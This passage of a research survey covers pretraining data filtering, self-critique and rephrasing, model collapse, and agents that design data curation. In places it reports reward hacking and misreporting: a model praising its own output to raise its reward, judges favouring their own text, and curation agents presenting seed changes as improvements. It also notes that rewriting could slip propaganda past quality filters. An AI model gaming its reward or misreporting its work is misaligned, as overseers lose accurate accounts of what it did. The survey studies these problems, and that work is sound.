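A filter can raise a model's average benchmark score and still remove text that some users need. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more pages on education and history than the unfiltered corpus, and fewer on business, law, entertainment and travel. The team also found that models trained on the filtered corpus were better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting text from Reddit and tweets in African American English, a loss that benchmarks made of exam questions would not reveal.

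DCLM's classifier makes a different error, giving low scores to some good pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a copy of it and examined pages that the copy gave almost no chance of being high quality. Many were well written and informative, and they often resembled news articles. The classifier had probably learned to recognise a format, because news is common in the random web pages used as unwanted examples and rare in the question-and-answer texts used as wanted ones.

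Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested for a similar bias in FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from Nemotron-CC. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose more. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. At a cut-off of 3, about 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Someone could use the same kind of rewriting to get propaganda into training data.

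The rubric explains some of this, since it marks down disorganised pages and the rewriting tidied them. But Llama's scores were also too high. Three people applied the same rubric to 100 pages, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages on which rewriting changed the score most, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, a classifier that imitates Llama will repeat its mistakes across billions of documents. Checking a few hundred scores by hand, including some from dialects and subjects that the rubric might undervalue, takes little work by comparison. Developers can also rewrite weak pages instead of discarding them, or have agents invent new filters, but they still need to test what each method loses.

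### Gains that shrink with scale

People choose the cut-off with small proxy runs, but the best choice for a small run may be too strict for a large one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the best 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a corpus. Keeping 3 percent worked best with little computing power, but looser filters did better as the runs grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) imitated a future in which text is scarce by shrinking Common Crawl and several filtered versions of it by the same factor, then training models on them with increasing computing power. With enough computing power, the unfiltered version gave the best results.

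One explanation is repetition. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a model can train on the same text about four times with little harm. A run of 10 trillion tokens would have to go through FineWeb-Edu nearly eight times, while a proxy run of 350 billion tokens would not use the whole dataset even once. Small runs therefore show the benefit of a strict filter without its main drawback. Repetition can't be the full explanation, though, because the shift appeared in the 2025 study even when no text was repeated. Larger models may also learn more from messy text than smaller ones do.

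*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, found no clear link between computing power and the best cut-off after allowing for noise. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order for models of 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.84. Small runs are therefore a reasonable way to reject bad filters, but a developer planning a very long run should test looser cut-offs and repeat the text in the small runs as often as the long run will.

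### Removing text because it works

Developers sometimes remove text that would have made a model more capable. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro with publicly downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. The company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

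*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

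The filter removed some ability, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of that. The filter may also have had less effect because it was applied late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new filtering presumably couldn't undo what K3 had learned in pretraining. Filtering from the start might remove more ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained on filtered data improved more slowly in the removed subject as computing power grew.

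A quality score could not have settled this choice, because the removed material may have been accurate, well written and useful. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A language model can sort documents by subject, but Moonshot had to weigh those harms and benefits and decide what counts as cyberattack material rather than ordinary programming.

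## Models that critique and rewrite text

Filters can only choose among existing documents, but language models can also change the text. Developers use them to do this in two ways, which people often confuse. In self-revision, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, usually to produce material for post-training. Rephrasing, the source of much of Olmo 3's midtraining data, starts from other people's documents and usually produces text for pretraining. Anyone can compare a rephrased text with the original document, whereas a model revising its own answer often has only the question and that answer to work from.

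### Constitutional AI

Developers used to make models less harmful by paying people to read pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one, tens of thousands of times. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic replaced those labels with a model's own judgements, guided by 16 short written principles. The procedure starts from a model that has learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm:

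1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program picks one of the principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 run four times per prompt.
4. A pretrained model trains on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. A program then prompts the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal about this reply. The model writes that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, then writes a new reply advising against it. Only the request and the new reply go into the training data, so the next model learns to give the better answer straight away.

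In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model labels the better one according to a given principle. The team trained a preference model on these 182,831 comparisons to predict which answer the judge would favour, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm.

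People still did much of the work. They compared pairs of answers for helpfulness 135,296 times, wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts (a model generated the rest), and judged the finished models in more than 18,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues also chose the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and reworded some because models trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances to their answers. When the judge model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became overconfident and the trained models learned to give extreme answers, so the team limited the recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

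The critiques may have contributed less than one would expect from the procedure. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. Large models did almost as well when the program skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly. The written principle probably mattered more, because the model had not seen it when writing its first answer.

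### From critique to reward

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop on general tasks, without any training. A model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises, up to four times. For instance, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. Its feedback was that a formula would be faster, and the revised program computed $n(n+1)/2$.

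Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies 74.6 percent of the time, and revision raised the share of programs the model managed to speed up from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. But its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. ChatGPT also did better with specific feedback, scoring 43.2 on a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, compared with 31.2 with vague feedback and zero with none.

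Moonshot AI used a model's judgments of its own answers as a training reward. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a trillion-parameter model, describes this method for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The model writes several answers, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and gets a higher reward for the ones it ranks higher. Some rubrics state general values, some target known ways of gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This assumes that getting better at judging proofs also makes a model better at judging stories, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

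More recent systems often use self-critique to supplement an outside check. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent flags its own bad steps, but these flags carry much less weight than the reward for completing the task. As judged independently by GPT-5.5, the accuracy of the flags rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent over 50 training steps. *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns questions about sound recordings, found that checking the final answer worked better with self-critique added. This takes a lot of computation, because eight answers to a question require 56 critiques. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a model to look for signs of gaming, such as answers stuffed with keywords from the rubric, and to propose changes to the rubric.

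It isn't clear whether the critic should keep learning. *What Is Missing* (2026) suggests that a critic that changes along with the model could give unstable feedback, and that a frozen one might be safer even if weaker. *AudioRSI*, however, reports better results with the changing critic.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Self-Refine's poor result in mathematics was typical of models at the time. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 percent after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review. When the researchers used the correct answers to tell GPT-4 when to stop revising, its mathematics score rose to 97.5 percent. This suggests that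 GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

They also found that some earlier gains came from weak comparisons. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, a model had to write a sentence containing a long list of given concepts, and revision raised the score from 44 to 67. But the first prompt had not clearly asked for all the concepts. With a clearer prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. When copies of a model debated each other, they scored 83.0 percent with nine answers, while a majority vote over the same number of answers scored 88.2 percent.

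Later work explains why the same procedure can help one model and harm another. If a model starts with accuracy $A$, fixes a share $R$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $H$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small Llama model that initially solved 17.4 percent of the school mathematics problems. When it revised its answers, it fixed 35.0 percent of the wrong ones and changed 19.1 percent of the right ones to wrong ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. Strong models have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose, so a model that started at 90 percent accuracy would lose about 14 points at the same two rates.

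Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer, whether to ask for a revision. For one model on the reading test, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. For another model on the cause-and-effect questions, the classifier blocked every revision, although revision would have raised accuracy by almost 28 points. Developers therefore need to test revision on each task and compare selective revision with never revising and always revising.

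Revision is more reliable when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values can be hard to find, but they can be checked by substitution. Revision removed an average of 66 percent of the models' errors, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles. On two sets of general reasoning and expert questions, that figure reached 13.25 percent. Across the types of task in one of those sets, gains were larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), though language models had rated how easy the answers were to check.

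Training can also make revision more effective. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a gain of 4.4 points from revision on a mathematics benchmark. Training raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 9.5 to 14.5 percent and cut the share of right answers it spoiled from 15.8 to 1.4 percent. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the model received outside feedback during training, through a reward that depended on the correct answers, and could then revise without it. Many current models already check their work while reasoning towards a first answer, which may be why Stav and colleagues found only small gains for the strongest model they tested.

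A critique therefore adds information when the model is better at checking an answer than at producing it, as with the logic puzzles, or when something outside the model, such as a program's test results, a source document or a stronger model, supplies what it lacks. If neither holds, the critique is mostly another guess. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that critique works poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and can't supply facts the model never learned.

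### Judges that favour their own text

A model that critiques its own writing may also be biased towards it. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and tended to favour them, and that this bias grew with the ability to recognise them.

A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that writes better answers than its rivals should rank its own first, so a high rate of self-preference doesn't prove bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, deals with this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first.

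Obvious remedies for self-preference do little. In the medical study, hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, so switching to another model in the family doesn't solve the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges scored answers against detailed rubrics, and more of it when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

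A small bias in the judge can grow during training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to raise its reward by praising its own output. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules, which praise could not influence, and separated the model's prediction from its comments. Training a model on its own output can also reinforce faults it already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns of this after studying several such methods, including training on drafts the model had refined and on answers it had scored.

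So self-critique seems safest as a minor part of a reward that also includes checks no judge can influence. Where no such check exists, a judge from an unrelated model family is better than the model that wrote the text, and people should read a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing avoids part of this problem because the original document supplies the facts. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced a rephrasing method called WRAP. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that was trained on ordinary web text mixed with pages rewritten as questions and answers predicted a varied collection of test documents better than models trained on twice as much real text.

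Nvidia then used the method at much larger scale, rephrasing two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC with five different instructions. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested each of those instructions separately, along with four of their own. For each instruction, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

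| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM's web corpus, without rephrasing | 13.77 |
| Nemotron-CC: questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Nemotron-CC: condensed version | 13.17 |
| Nemotron-CC: Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Nemotron-CC: list of facts | 13.11 |
| Nemotron-CC: textbook-style passage | 11.81 |
| New: mathematical word problem with solution | 15.31 |
| New: table with a question | 14.83 |
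| New: list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| New: step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |

For four of Nvidia's five instructions, the rephrased text did worse than unrephrased text from DCLM. Seed noise was 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the order of the last two rows means little, but the range from 11.81 to 15.31 is much too wide to be noise. Some of the gain may come from text that resembles the tests. With the best rephrasing model, the table format raised scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 18.7 points but lowered scores from 9.25 to 7.66 on a test of choosing sensible endings.

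The instruction mattered much more than the size of the rephrasing model. Gemma models with 1 billion parameters did about as well as ones with 12 or 27 billion, though 0.27 billion was too few. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, gave the best results even though it often failed to follow the instructions. Only 68 percent of its word problems had complete solutions, compared with 100 percent for a Qwen model of the same size, so a check for completeness would have favored the worse model. The Qwen model kept repeating itself, and 115 of 1,000 outputs began with the same text. Niklaus and colleagues concluded that variety mattered more than neat formatting.

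Small models also reduce the computing power needed for rephrasing. Hugging Face produced 486 billion tokens this way in about 14,700 chip-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset made with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 chip-hours for 400 billion tokens. *RePro* (2025) compared rephrasing with using the same total computing power for longer training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased text beat one trained for longer on the best original documents in all five categories of test. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a further improvement of 2.0 to 3.1 points over Nvidia's rephrased text.

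Moonshot used rephrasing to avoid repeating good documents too often. An early version of Kimi K2 trained on the same encyclopedic text in three ways, and Moonshot tested its recall with short factual questions:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated 10 times | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version, repeated 10 times | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions, used once each | 28.94% |

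Most of the gain came from the first rephrasing, and Moonshot made at most two rephrased versions of its other large collections of factual text. To preserve details, a program split long documents into short pieces, and a model rewrote them in order, using the surrounding text as context. A separate check compared the meaning of each new passage with its source. For mathematics, the model rewrote documents as study notes. *Kimi K2* still lists invented facts and unintended toxic content among the unsolved problems.

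A developer can also leave a document unchanged and put a model's critique in front of it, as in *Introspective X Training* (2026). A rubric that doesn't suit the document can spoil the critique. In one of the paper's examples, a code snippet received a score of 1, partly because the rubric expected prose.

### Choosing a treatment for each passage

Most rephrasing projects apply the same instruction to every document, although some pages need only light cleaning and others are better left alone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose a treatment for each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. It can drop the passage, leave it untouched or send it for cleaning. Cleaning has up to three stages:

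- A very small model lists the lines to delete, such as advertisements and menus.
- A 4-billion-parameter model repairs broken tables, formulas and grammar.
- The same model adds explanations or missing steps of reasoning.

For the second and third stages, the choosing model also writes an instruction specific to the passage, such as which table to fix.

To create training examples, a much larger Qwen model first proposed a plan for each passage. The smaller models carried out the plan, and the large model compared the results with the originals. It then removed any stages of the plan that changed almost nothing or did damage. When a rewrite lost information or introduced errors, the large model wrote a corrected instruction and had the smaller model try again, up to five times. This process produced about 300,000 examples. Testing the plans is useful because a small model can fail to carry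 out a plan that looks sensible.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the treated text averaged 47.66 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 44.79 for the raw text and 45.74 for the best single cleaning method. Choosing a treatment also took less compute than applying all three stages to every passage worth keeping. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it took 782 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations) instead of 1,236, and the score was slightly higher, 39.99 against 39.59.

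Cleaning the data still took 13 times as much computing as training that small model on it. Training on 20 billion tokens takes about 60 exaFLOPs, at six operations per parameter and token. The method makes sense for a much larger model, or for a dataset that many teams will use.

DataOrchestra is more flexible than a fixed pipeline, but it is still a model component. People defined the possible treatments and their order, and the model can't invent a new one. (DataEvolve, an earlier project, gives a model more freedom to change the procedure.)

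To check accuracy, the team had the large Qwen model judge whether each method had lost information or added false statements. It rated DataOrchestra well ahead of its rivals, but it had also supplied and corrected the training examples, so it was partly evaluating its own work. The benchmark scores don't depend on that judge, but they can miss factual errors. REWIRE, which lets a model expand a text freely, added more false information and still did well on some knowledge tests. A developer who relied only on the scores could train a model on many invented facts without noticing.

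### Training on model-written text

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on text written by the one before. This is called model collapse. Any sample of text leaves out some rare words and facts, so the next model gives them a lower probability, and its own text leaves out even more. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for bell-shaped distributions. If synthetic samples completely replace real ones for $T$ generations, the expected distance from the true distribution is at least

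$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{T^2 d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{128\pi\, n_{\min}}\right),$$

where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Here $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions and $n_{\min}$ the smallest sample size. Doubling the number of generations requires four times as many samples to keep this minimum the same. But the result depends on complete replacement, and keeping even 1 percent real data changes the picture.

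Developers who rephrase web pages rarely replace all of the original text. Niklaus and colleagues compared rephrased text alone with an equal mixture of rephrased and original text. The mixture scored higher for all four of their formats, by 0.1 points for word problems and 2.0 points for tutorials. Adding original text mainly restored skills that need varied, natural language, such as choosing a sensible continuation. Mixtures with 10 to 90 percent synthetic text all beat the unrephrased baseline, and the best results came between 60 and 80 percent. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports similar results from larger tests, in which synthetic text alone did not beat natural text but a mixture could speed up learning. Huang, Wang and colleagues got good results without a separate mixing step, probably because their method leaves good passages untouched.

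*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof and the experiments can both be right, because the proof concerns simplified models trained on ever more data, where a small systematic error in the synthetic part eventually limits improvement. The experiments use limited data, so a document from which a model learns more per token can be worth a small error. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives an exact condition, in another simplified setting, under which adding a stage of training on synthetic data beats training on the same real data alone.

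The source of the synthetic text's content also matters. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) lists common ways to make synthetic text useful, including using a generator stronger than the model being trained, adding outside information, and checking final answers with a program. Rephrasing a web page brings in outside information, while a model writing from a bare prompt can draw only on what it learned in its own training.

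However, nearly all of the experiments with rephrasing cover only one generation. They don't show what happens when a model trained on rephrased pages writes some of the pages in the next crawl, then rephrases that crawl to train its successor. New crawls already contain a lot of unlabelled model-written text. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping their older collections of human writing and recording which documents a model has written or changed. An agent can easily keep these records, which nobody can reliably reconstruct later from the text alone.

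## Agents that design the data procedure

Where DataOrchestra chose among ready-made treatments, a designing agent writes the curation policy itself, usually by repeating a loop:

1. Look at a sample of the data and note its faults or gaps.
2. Write a policy, either as a script or as instructions for another model.
3. Apply the policy to produce a training set.
4. Measure the result, by training a model on the set or by asking a judge model to score it.
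5. Revise the policy and start again.

Step 4 takes the most compute, and how an agent does it depends on the stage of training. A fine-tuning run can take minutes, so an agent can train a model on every candidate set. A realistic pretraining test takes hundreds of billions of tokens, so an agent has to rely on a judge model, as DataEvolve does, or on very small proxy runs, as AutoData does.

### DataEvolve: cleaning instructions for academic text

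A large corpus contains hundreds of categories of text, each with its own faults. Scientific pages have broken citations and garbled equations, for example, while computer science pages have corrupted symbols around the code. Experts would need a long time to write cleaning instructions for every category. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, describe DataEvolve, which writes the instructions automatically. It works on each category separately and gives four jobs to language models:

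| Role | Model | Job in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | GPT-4o-mini | Reads 100 documents and lists their faults |
| Designer | o4-mini | Writes or revises the cleaning instructions |
| Cleaner | gpt-oss-120b | Applies the instructions to 500 documents |
| Judge | GPT-5-mini | Compares 50 cleaned documents with the originals and scores each pair from 1 to 10 |

The judge also reports which known faults the instructions missed and where the instructions were unclear to the cleaner. The system keeps a growing list of faults and a record of every version of the instructions with its average score. In the next round, the designer revises the best-scoring version so far. Each round uses new documents, so the designer can't simply fit the instructions to a few examples. After 30 rounds, the cleaner applies the best-scoring version to the whole category.

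Mi and colleagues ran this on eight categories of academic text from Nemotron-CC, which reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. The instructions for different categories were much alike. They told the cleaner to delete menus, advertisements, repeated sentences and personal details, tidy the formatting, and leave the rest of the text alone. They also listed what to protect, such as theorem statements in mathematics and clinical units in medicine. The better versions gave measurable thresholds instead of vague descriptions, and had the cleaner delete doubtful fragments rather than repair them. The agents therefore settled on cleaning the text rather than rephrasing it, although rephrasing was popular at the time.

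To test the result, the team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of each kind of text:

| Training text | Average of 18 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw academic text | 40.17 | 27.49 |
| Same text, lower-scoring instructions | 41.20 | 32.55 |
| Same text, best-scoring instructions | 44.13 | 46.13 |
| DCLM | 42.42 | 28.54 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 36.52 | 28.38 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 36.29 | 25.53 |

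Cleaning the text raised the average score by 3.96 points, but about seven-eighths of that came from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, two medical exams and a test of everyday knowledge. The model trained on raw text did little better than guessing on all four. Mi and colleagues think that facts were easier to learn from cleaned text. The model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, since a model can know a fact and still fail to match it to the right option. The everyday knowledge score nearly doubled, from 20.3 to 39.1, which seems a large gain to attribute to cleaner academic papers. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write out the answer, the score rose by only 1.3 points.

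The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 65.3 to 62.2, and scores on tests of physical and social common sense fell slightly. Mi and colleagues suspect these scores fell because cleaning removed conversational language.

### Academic text against the general web

The agents' corpus beat FineWeb-Edu by 7.61 points, but the raw academic text was already 3.65 points ahead before the agents processed it. Nearly half of the lead therefore came from the researchers' choice of source and subject. FineWeb-Edu's average also includes scores of 3.0 on a reasoning test and 0.7 on TriviaQA, which are so low that the model was probably not answering in the expected form.

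DCLM, a stronger competitor, scored 2.25 points above the raw academic text and 1.71 below the cleaned text. On broader tests it was well ahead of the cleaned text, scoring 42.9 against 26.7 on TriviaQA and 70.4 against 62.2 on HellaSwag. A developer who wanted a general-purpose model would probably choose DCLM or mix it with the cleaned text.

Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with general corpora may be unfair, and base their argument on comparing cleaned text with raw text. That comparison is fair, but no person wrote cleaning instructions for the same eight categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents did better than an engineer would have with a day or two per category.

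### Using a judge in place of training runs

Thirty rounds for each of eight categories produced 240 versions of the instructions. Testing each version with a 500-billion-token training run would have been far too expensive, so the project depended on the judge. As with any judge model, the agents may learn to produce text that it rates highly but that isn't better for training. DataEvolve's judge also looks at documents one at a time, so it can't detect that a whole corpus is losing its informal language, because each document looks better after cleaning.

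Some evidence suggests that the judge's scores are useful, since the best-scoring instructions beat the lower-scoring ones by 2.93 points after training. But this was a single comparison between versions that the judge rated differently. It is less clear whether the judge can pick the best of several good versions from 50 documents each, and a version may get the top score partly by luck.

Small training runs would not easily solve this. Mi and colleagues found that differences between instructions often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that the ranking could reverse during training. A short run could mislead the designer as badly as the judge can.

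Applying the instructions also took a lot of compute. The cleaner, gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needed roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations to read 672 billion tokens and write 504 billion. Training the 3-billion-parameter test model took fewer operations, 9 × 10²¹. As with DataOrchestra, using this much compute makes sense only if developers reuse the cleaned text.

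### AutoData: a search over selection programs

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested every candidate policy by training models on the documents it selected, using tiny models to limit the compute needed. Their agent started from ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already filtered and balanced, and had to choose 2.6 percent of its 553 million documents without editing the text. It wrote a program that chose documents using measurements prepared in advance: length, variety of wording, topic, format, and how well a small language model predicted the text.

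For each program, the system trained four models with 125 million parameters, each on 0.42 billion tokens with a different random seed. This took about ten minutes on four chips. The agent saw the score and a summary of earlier attempts, then wrote another program. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each made 200 attempts at each of two goals: predicting unseen ClimbMix text well, measured in bits per byte, and scoring high on CORE, an average over 22 tasks. A search of 200 attempts used about 130 chip-hours.

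The best program for the prediction goal picked a third of its documents at random. It divided the other candidates into groups of three, added some random noise to their scores, and took the highest scorer from each group. The score favoured varied wording and text that was easy to predict, but it rewarded predictability mainly when the wording was varied, because repetitive boilerplate is also easy to predict.

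Meng and colleagues then used the two winning programs, without changes, to train larger models. The table gives bits per byte on unseen ClimbMix text, where lower is better:

| Selection method | 125M parameters | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| AutoData, prediction goal | 0.9475 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, CORE goal | 0.9529 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
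| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Middle range of predictability | 0.9605 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
| DCLM's classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

Both programs beat all three human-designed methods at every size, but so did picking documents at random. Random selection did better than the human-designed methods partly because the test text came from ClimbMix. A random sample has the same composition as the test text, so any method that changes the composition is at a disadvantage. The human-designed methods were also meant for messier collections.

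Random choice is therefore the right baseline, and the agent barely beat it. The gain was about 0.1 percent for the smallest model and had disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. The program that did best on the smallest model was no better than random choice at 897 million parameters, where the other program did best. Someone choosing between them after the small runs could not have known this. On CORE, the largest model scored 0.273 with the agent's selection and 0.261 with a random one, but the agent's score varied by about 0.013 between seeds, and none of the gains on CORE were statistically significant.

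The choice of language model strongly influenced what the search tried. In the search for better prediction, GPT-5.5 used small competitions between documents in 91 percent of its programs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro never did, and mostly set quotas for different kinds of text. Gemini also almost never used topic, while the other two used it in about nine programs out of ten. Running several models might widen a search more than giving one model extra attempts.

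More information about each document didn't help much. With only two measurements of wording and length, GPT-5.5 found a program about as good as its best one with all eight measurements. Counts of factual and reasoning errors, which another language model supplied, gave the best result, but the margin was smaller than the variation between random seeds. ClimbMix may have had little room for improvement, and an agent that started from rougher text would have more.

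### Curation-Bench: competent work, narrow ideas

Agents get much better feedback in fine-tuning, because they can train the actual model in every round. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents this way in an environment called Curation-Bench. In the main task, an agent chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, the agent could inspect the pool, write scripts and submit a selection. A fixed program then checked the selection for overlap with the test questions, trained the model and returned its scores on eight benchmarks.

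| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| Random 10,000 examples | 31.9 |
| ARDS, a published method | 33.2 |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The best agent did about as well as the best published methods. The agents were also reliable, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds.

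An agent's score is the best of its ten rounds, measured on the same benchmarks it got feedback from, so it is somewhat inflated. The best of ten random selections scored 32.5, 0.6 points above their average, so taking the best of ten tries could alone explain up to a third of Claude Code's lead over random selection. The comparison with LESS is fairer because LESS used about as much compute as the agent's ten rounds and also targeted the test tasks.

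The agents had few ideas. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources and adding examples about text in images, which scored 33.06. It spent most of the other rounds changing how many examples came from each source and finished at 33.74. Many of these changes moved the score by little more than the variation between random selections. The agents often justified their choices with phrases like "increase diversity", without measurements to support them. Some changed the random seed and treated the result as an improvement in the data.

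Kang and colleagues then gave Claude Code different kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | Average | Best | Rounds with a new kind of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| A list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must state evidence and a hypothesis each round | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

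Optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its scripts. The agent would mention clustering or training dynamics in its notes, then adjust the source proportions again. This made sense over ten rounds, because a small adjustment takes little work and often improves results slightly, while a new method takes more work and usually fails at first.

Requiring the agent to adapt a published method removed that easy option. After several failures, the agent tried selecting the examples that were hardest for the model, then removed the very hardest of these because they often contained incoherent answers. This selection scored 34.9, compared with 34.5 for ICONS with ten times as many examples.

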